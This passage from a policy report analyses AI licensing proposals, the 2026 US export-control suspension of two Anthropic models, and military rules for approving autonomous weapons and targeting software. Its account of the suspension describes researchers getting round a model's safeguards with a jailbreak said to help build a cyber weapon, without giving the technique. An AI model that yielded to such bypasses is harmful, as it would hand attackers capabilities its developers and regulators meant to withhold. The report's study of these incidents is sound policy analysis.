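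The principles on speed limits and pacing come closer to requiring permission. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the power to block applies to a particular training run, it is closer to authorising a system than to licensing a company. The wait resembles the waiting period in American merger law, under which companies notify the government of a large merger, normally wait 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials intervene.

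Licences and waiting periods differ most when officials are slow or overworked. A company that hears nothing must keep waiting for a licence, but it may proceed once a waiting period ends. With a waiting period, an agency with too few experts would therefore let dangerous training go ahead by default. A waiting period also makes it harder for an official to favour an established company, because delay alone cannot keep a rival out.

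### Conditions, suspension and appeal

A licence lets an authority set different conditions for each company. One developer might have to keep its model weights on isolated computers, and another might need new approval before any training run ten times larger than its last. The authority can tighten these conditions after an incident without shutting the company down.

The Sanders–Casar bill relies on much heavier sanctions. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", and Wilkins reports ten-year bans from the industry for individual employees. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sanders and Casar compare the sentences to those for unlawfully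 developing nuclear weapons. A fine of $1 million a day, which could total as little as $365 million for a year's violation, would hardly deter a company that was close to building something that could disempower humanity. But severe penalties are a bad response to a late report or a badly kept record, and engineers who fear prison may be slower to tell the authority about a mistake.

Suspending a developer is awkward once many customers depend on its model. If the authority suspended the developer in Case A, the company might have to switch off the service while planning staff were using it during an operation. A sensible suspension order would first stop new training and new customers, and give existing users time to switch products unless the danger was immediate.

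The Administrative Procedure Act already generally requires American agencies to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing a licence. An agency may skip this step if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The company can then challenge the decision in court. An AI statute would have to add deadlines, because if an appeal takes two years, the model may be obsolete by the time the company wins.

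In September 2026 the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won the November midterm elections, and Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement. Such a bill might avoid the problems of a new department, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current text mentions once without defining.

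### China's filing system

China already requires advance clearance for many public AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise society must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

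What China officially calls a "filing" is in practice an authorisation of a particular service, because a provider has to wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to complete the filing before launching. Providers apply through the regulator's provincial offices. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had completed filings for 302 services, 238 of them in that year. In 2024 local offices also registered 105 applications that only used a model with a completed filing. This simpler process avoids examining the same model repeatedly.

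The 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* describes the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. These include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also content that undermines state power or violates "core socialist values". Assessors draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

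This is good evidence that a government can examine hundreds of AI services a year without stopping the industry, but much weaker evidence that a licence can prevent catastrophes, because the questions mainly concern what a chatbot tells the public. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The consumer version of the model in Case A would need a filing, but a private version for military planners, the target-ranking software and the drone would not.

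### Free speech and fair procedure

The United States could not simply copy the Chinese tests. The First Amendment makes courts deeply suspicious of prior restraint, an official order that stops expression in advance. Opponents of licensing can argue that a model's answers are the company's speech, or information that its users have a right to receive, and that the model itself is speech because it consists of code and numbers.

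In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but it never issued a new ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have reasons to regulate what the code does. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection, because people do not write or read them to exchange ideas. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

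A licence is therefore safer in court if it concerns what a model can do and how well the company secures it. Testing whether a model can break into a power station's computers has little to do with opinions, unlike testing whether its answers are politically acceptable.

If a court did treat the licence as a restraint on speech, procedural safeguards might save it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide within a short, fixed period, that the censor go to court and prove its case, and that a judge rule promptly. Congress could write these safeguards into an AI law, but the government would then have to show that a model is unsafe. Licensing appeals to its supporters because it requires the developer to show that the model is safe. Neither side could prove much with current tests, so whichever side had the burden of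 proof would often lose.

Objections based on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, are easier to meet. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend a horse trainer's licence without a prior hearing after one of his horses failed a drug test, but required a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI authority could likewise act immediately in an emergency and hear the company within days. Hearings would not fix a vague offence, however. People must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids, and a researcher could hardly know in advance whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. Congress would need to replace that phrase with published tests and thresholds before making the offence punishable by prison.

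## Export licences used on AI models

The US government used existing export controls, rather than a new licensing law, to stop a company from offering a frontier model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these controls, which govern sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad, to two of Anthropic's models. Within hours the company had switched both off for every customer in the world.

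### Lists, letters and deemed exports

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and other strictly military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses.

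Only the arms regulations include a general duty to register. A registered arms maker must renew its registration every year and notify the State Department at least 60 days before selling control of the firm to a foreign buyer. The government therefore already knows who makes the drone in Case C. The contractor in Case B probably has to register too, since target-selection software is hard to describe as civilian. But the developer in Case A could sell a general-purpose model worldwide without ever dealing with BIS.

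BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 dual-use goods, programs and kinds of technical data. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. Software that anyone may obtain and pass on is generally exempt, as *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains, so the rules do little to restrict open-weight models.

An item can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, but it affects many researchers at American AI companies.

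BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. In August 2022 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence.

A letter of this kind is the closest thing to a company licence that a Western government has used on a frontier model. The company must stop, apply and wait, and officials can change the terms later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as in a "Commerce Department licensing regime". But the letter covered only two named models, and Anthropic could go on training new models and selling its older ones. In this respect it was more like a requirement for product authorisation, which officials imposed after the product had gone on sale.

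### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

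Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to export either model anywhere or to provide it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

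The reason Lutnick gave was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

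Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

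Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic added that every model it tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the demonstration itself was not alarming, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because a technique that works on an easy task might also work on a hard one. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

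On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. The company asked the court to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Three days later Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

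Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

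It is unclear why the government changed its mind. Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. In July, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. The two sides contradict each other on whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first.

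### Whether a prompt is an export

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to check a contract, and receives an answer. The US Commerce Department can require a licence for this exchange only if it involves an item that export law covers and providing access to that item counts as an export.

The model does not clearly meet the first condition. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. The Biden administration had added a category for certain model weights to the control list in January 2025, but Commerce had never enforced it. Lutnick relied instead on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential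 to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had not used this power before.

The second condition is harder to meet because the weights stayed in Virginia and the lawyer received only text. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to such use, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce cannot currently regulate remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law.

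If the same lawyer, a Canadian citizen on a temporary visa, sends the prompt from New York, nothing crosses a border. Commerce would then have to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the weights, architecture or source code has probably not received a release. An Anthropic engineer who can open the weights is more likely to have received one, so the order had a firmer basis for covering foreign staff with such access than for covering customers.

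Commerce could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on many of its answers. The essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Skilled engineers can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat access to a model as one merely because distillation is possible. The analogy is good but not decisive, since Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation to extract abilities from its models.

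Rozenshtein also suggests treating some of a model's answers as technology. An answer that contains information necessary for building controlled cyberattack tools might qualify, and the user has clearly received it, but an answer that checks a contract would not qualify. Lutnick's order covered the models themselves, whereas this theory would support a ban on dangerous answers, and a ban on all access only if the company's filters could not stop those answers.

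The order was also broader than the regulation Lutnick cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The order required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

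An ordinary prompt is probably not an export under the existing rules. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case will not produce a final ruling on this question.

An interim rule that took effect on 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has since formally rescinded the Biden-era rule. This removes the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts remote access by controlling the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold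 is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This control applies to the shipment or transfer of chips, so it does not depend on treating a prompt as an export. BIS can still send "is informed" letters, so a developer could receive another order like the one in June.

### What the order lacked

Lutnick's letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern, and a company can hardly fix a fault without knowing what it is. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, so the evidence would have to go to the company in confidence, and to a judge if the company appealed. Officials should also have to compare the model with others already on sale. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for this comparison in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*,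 2026). The comparison would not always favour the company, because officials might conclude that the other models need restricting too.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. An authority could use such scores to explain its orders. But it should not simply adopt a scale that the companies wrote for themselves, and it would need its own testers to do the scoring.

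A right to reply before the order would have done little harm if only Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew of the bypass, but the delay would have been dangerous if criminals were already using it. The Administrative Procedure Act's rule on notice, with its exception for public safety, would suit both situations. Written notice would also have produced a record of whether officials asked Anthropic to fix the model and what the company answered.

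The order was too broad for the problem. Lutnick targeted foreigners, but Americans lost access as well because the company could not tell which users were foreign. An allied army using the model as in Case A would also have lost it, over a fault in the model's cybersecurity filters. The later steps fit the risk better. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users one by one, and Fable 5 came back with a filter for the disputed behaviour. Neither step was necessarily possible within 90 minutes. An authority that wants graded remedies has to require developers to prepare for them before release, for example by building identity checks and a way to turn off particular abilities.

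The order also had no end date. Liccardo and colleagues asked what criteria and timeline Commerce would use to restore access, and who would decide. If the order had expired after 14 days unless Lutnick renewed it in writing, it would have run out on 26 June, when he eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 but was not yet ready to release Fable 5. Officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 still posed a risk, or let it return four days sooner than it did. A deadline should be renewable because officials may need more time, but each renewal should require fresh findings.

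These safeguards are limited because a company that agrees to a government request has no order to appeal against. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same month, after a request from the administration, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government. If Congress made formal orders slower and easier to challenge, officials might rely more on private pressure, so a law would also have to require officials to record and disclose such requests.

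### The case for a fast power

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the argument that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. A company can restore a service suspended by mistake, while the harm from an attack on a power grid could not be undone. A universal jailbreak could also spread online within hours, so a regulator that had to finish a hearing first would act too late.

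However, suspension also harms security, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws in their software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Their best argument was that a shutdown weakens defenders while attackers keep using other tools. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick's letter did not restrict, was among those that reproduced the results in Amazon's report.

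Few people in the dispute opposed the idea of an emergency power. Anthropic said in its first statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Rasser wants purpose-built emergency powers with proportionate remedies. Such a law is also the best answer to suspicions that the government is pursuing a vendetta against a company. Those suspicions were hard to dispel in June because the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

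A reasonable version of this power would let officials immediately suspend a specific ability, or the whole model if nothing narrower would work, given written evidence of serious and imminent danger. The order would lapse within days unless a judge or an independent panel extended it. The power would work only on models that a company runs on its own servers. In Case C, an order to the developer could stop the next shipment but not switch off the drones already delivered.

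## How armed forces approve AI systems now

Once the maker of the drone in Case C delivers it, the armed force that bought it is responsible for the remaining checks. In most countries the only regular check, if there is one, is a legal review of new weapons. The United States also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, while Britain and NATO have adopted broader policies on military AI.

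### The legal review of new weapons

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires weapons reviews. The duty arises when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, so it covers imported weapons as well as those made at home. Reviewers must determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They also check whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal, expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

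The Protocol lets each state decide who reviews its weapons and does not require it to publish the results. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews. The United States never ratified the Protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Counts by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggest that at most about 20 states are known to have a regular review procedure, though others may review their weapons without disclosing it.

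The review works best for weapons whose effects depend mainly on their design. A soldier aims a rifle, so a lawyer can approve the rifle without knowing where the soldier will fight. The drone in Case C does its own aiming, and whether it can do so lawfully depends on its surroundings. Suppose that in tests it attacks 95% of the military vehicles it sees and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. At those rates, on a front line where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it would attack 855 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle. On a motorway where only 10 in 1,000 are military, it would attack about ten of each.

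A legal reviewer could approve the drone for the front line only. But the law sets no acceptable error rate, so the reviewer has to rely on engineers' tests and then judge whether the error rate is acceptable. Retraining the model could also make the test results obsolete. The Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again when a modification changes how it works, but this is hard to apply to a weapon that keeps learning in the field. The simplest solution is to freeze the model during use and test each new version before units receive it.

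Decision-support systems fit Article 36 even less well. An army that lets software propose its targets has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, but the software injures nobody by itself, and armies do not submit maps or binoculars for legal review. A lawyer who did review the target-ranking software in Case B would probably conclude that officers can use it lawfully provided they check its recommendations. The lawyer would learn little from the software's design about automation bias, the tendency of users to stop checking.

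### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense sets out its additional rules in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive, first issued in 2012, is departmental policy, not an act of Congress.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. It also does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target. Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 revision, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials often cite this nonexistent requirement. An official made the same mistake in June 2026, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

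The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates without further human input. The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined, on the grounds that the right level varies with the weapon and the battlefield.

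Programme staff first have to work out whether the directive applies. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. It also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Most autonomous weapons within its scope need senior approval. The exemptions are:

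- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by attacking objects and not people;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack.

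An operator-supervised weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. The programme is supposed to record why an exemption applies before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval only if the service developing it asks.

A weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice, and all three officials have to agree each time.

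| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Equipment, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
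| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, including against enemy action |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials also verify that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for further input. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

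For most programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can build early prototypes without senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations, so using one in exercises or experiments does not count. A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made would apparently need approval only before fielding.

The testing rules apply even to weapons exempt from senior approval. Testers must examine hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After the initial operational tests, they check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Under the directive, the risk of unintended attacks must be acceptable given the mission, but it explicitly need not be the lowest possible. The directive sets no maximum error rate.

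The weapon needs a new approval from the senior officials only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what they approved.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver removes the two approvals and their checklists, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Under 10 U.S.C. § 130g, the secretary of defense must now tell the defence committees in Congress about any waiver within 30 days, and give its reason and expected duration.

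### Revisions and the public record

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy memo that aims to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, according to the law firm. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, but it is unclear whether Hegseth intended that.

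The requirement for human judgement probably remains in force despite the memo. The Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy in March, and again in April in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), however, argues that the memo apparently removed it.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the January 2023 text is the latest version known to be public. The defence committees should know whether the directive has changed, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify them of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

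In November, Hegseth also issued a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons may already be exempt from the directive's senior review because they defend bases or vehicles by shooting at objects.

Very little is public about how many weapons have gone through the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in February 2023 Breaking Defense could not find out whether any had since. Later that year the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

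A count of zero does not by itself show whether the rule is strict or irrelevant. The rule may have discouraged anyone from proposing an autonomous weapon, or every programme may have qualified for an exemption.

Congress has since required the secretary to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2024), writing shortly before enactment, described the provision as covering weapons under review, weapons that officials did not approve, and waivers. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. However, an unclassified report to a committee is not always published, and the Pentagon could put most of the useful details in the annex.

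### Britain and NATO

Britain's defence ministry took a broader approach in *JSP 936*, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, which covers AI across defence, including software not used in weapons. Each main part of the ministry has to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. More serious risks need approval from more senior people, up to ministers in the gravest cases. New weapons still need a separate Article 36 review.

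Under these rules, the planning assistant in Case A and the target-ranking software in Case B both need an assessment, whether or not lawyers count them as weapons. The weakness is that the level of approval depends on the assessed risk, so a project team that underestimates the risk can keep the decision away from ministers. In the United States, by contrast, a clearly autonomous weapon has to go to the same senior officials however safe the project team thinks it is.

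NATO defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, with a representative from each member state, to help put the alliance's principles for responsible AI into practice. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that companies and public bodies could use to check their projects against those principles. A small country could use the standard instead of inventing its own tests. But NATO does not approve its members' weapons, and the board cannot stop a member from using a system that falls short, so certification would be compulsory only where a national ministry required it.

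### Case B and Case C under the American rules

The target-ranking software in Case B would probably not need the Pentagon's senior review. If officials treat it as a separate analysis tool, the directive does not apply, because the software is not a weapon system. If they treat it as part of a weapon, that weapon is probably semi-autonomous. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking selected targets by priority, provided that the operator keeps control of the decision. The weapon would then need testing and a legal review, but not the senior officials' approval.

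The exemption applies even if the officer accepts every recommendation within seconds. It would no longer apply if the contractor removed the officer and connected the software directly to armed drones, because the combined system would then select and attack targets by itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone, although the software commanding it increasingly makes the lethal decision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds a similar gap for AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders.

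In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, apparently because the data were out of date. NOTUS reports that the strike drew attention to the use of AI models to identify targets, but does not establish that a model recommended the school. The software in Case B could make the same kind of mistake even with an officer formally in control throughout.

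Other rules may partly fill the gap. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trump's June memorandum also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems and common methods for testing them. These measures could cover Case B, but assessing a model does not authorise its use for choosing targets.

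The directive does cover the drone in Case C. None of the exemptions fits an offensive weapon that nobody can supervise once it loses its link, so it needs both approvals. The developers would have to show what happens if the drone cannot find a target within the permitted time and area. Since it cannot contact an operator, it would have to abort automatically, perhaps by landing or disabling its warhead. The commander would exercise human judgement by choosing when and where to launch it.

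A drone's category might depend on the order it is given. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a general type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count. A drone ordered to attack any enemy lorry in a valley would be autonomous, but the same drone ordered to attack one convoy might not be.

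Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks. If the Pentagon counted a swarm that did this as semi-autonomous, the maker of the drone in Case C could avoid senior review by presenting it as a weapon for attacking convoys that someone has already seen.

The drone's maker could also give it a mode in which an operator approves each target. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if the service does not intend it to have an autonomous mode as well, but the same hardware may be capable of both. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's head said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive requires commanders to get approval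 before using an exempt weapon in a way that needs it. If a drone's autonomous mode is a software setting, this rule may be the only safeguard against using that mode without approval.

### Approving one's own weapons

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the organisation that wants the weapon also approves it, usually in secret. In the American procedure, every official who approves, advises on or waives the review works for the Pentagon, and the directive limits the working group to federal employees and serving military personnel. The department's own lawyers oversee the legal review. In 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked for transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

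Self-approval is particularly weak when the person in charge wants speed. The under secretaries who can refuse a weapon work for Secretary Hegseth, who said that barriers to testing and evaluation were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Pentagon's operational testing office is separate from the programmes it examines, but the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article describes a Senate committee's proposal to write the existing review into law, which would make it harder for a secretary to abandon.

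Defence ministries reply that nobody else could do the job. Judging the drone in Case C requires knowing about enemy camouflage and jamming, the planned tactics and the other weapons available. Much of this is secret, and an enemy that learned how the drone recognises lorries could disguise its own. Commanders are also answerable for the attack. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. If an outside body approved the weapon, a commander might blame that body when the weapon failed.

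Armed forces also have reason to be careful, since an unreliable weapon may miss the enemy or kill their own troops. Horowitz told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first. His argument is persuasive for faults that soldiers will notice, but less so for a drone that destroys every enemy lorry and a few civilian ones, because the drone still does what the army wanted and its errors harm foreigners.

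The reply is a good argument for leaving the final decision with the armed forces, but it does not justify the present degree of secrecy. An enemy would gain almost nothing from learning that the Pentagon had reviewed six weapons, refused one and waived the review for two. Secrecy about test results is easier to defend, but people outside the chain of command can also hold security clearances. In some countries, members of parliamentary committees and outside inspectors of defence bodies already do. They could check that officials held the review, saw the test results and recorded their reasons, while the armed forces still chose the weapons.

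## US bills to put military AI approval into law

A defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress's approval. Between March and June 2026, Democratic senators introduced five bills that would put approvals or limits for military AI into law, partly in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors' best hope was the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress treats as must-pass.

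### Written approval for high-consequence uses

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) covers far more software than Directive 3000.09. The secretary of defense would have to designate these uses of AI as high-consequence applications:

- selecting targets for a nuclear weapon, or launching or detonating one;
- supporting decisions about lethal targeting, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets;
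- supporting cyber operations that are likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems;
- operating autonomous weapons, whether or not someone supervises them;
- identifying, tracking or profiling Americans inside the United States.

The secretary could add other uses that carry a material risk of death, unlawful force or major mission failure. The first item on the list makes little sense because another section of the bill bans AI from selecting nuclear targets or carrying out a launch at all.

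No high-consequence application could go into operational use until a senior official had determined in writing that it met the bill's requirements. The secretary would choose the official, who would have to rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before signing, the official would have to ensure that the Pentagon had tested the application under realistic conditions, completed a legal and policy review, and recorded its intended missions, its known limitations and the ways it could fail. Operators would need training and clear procedures for overriding the system or switching it off. The Pentagon would also have to keep logs for later investigations and monitor the system after deployment. These requirements apply "as appropriate to the application", which leaves the official some room to skip a check.

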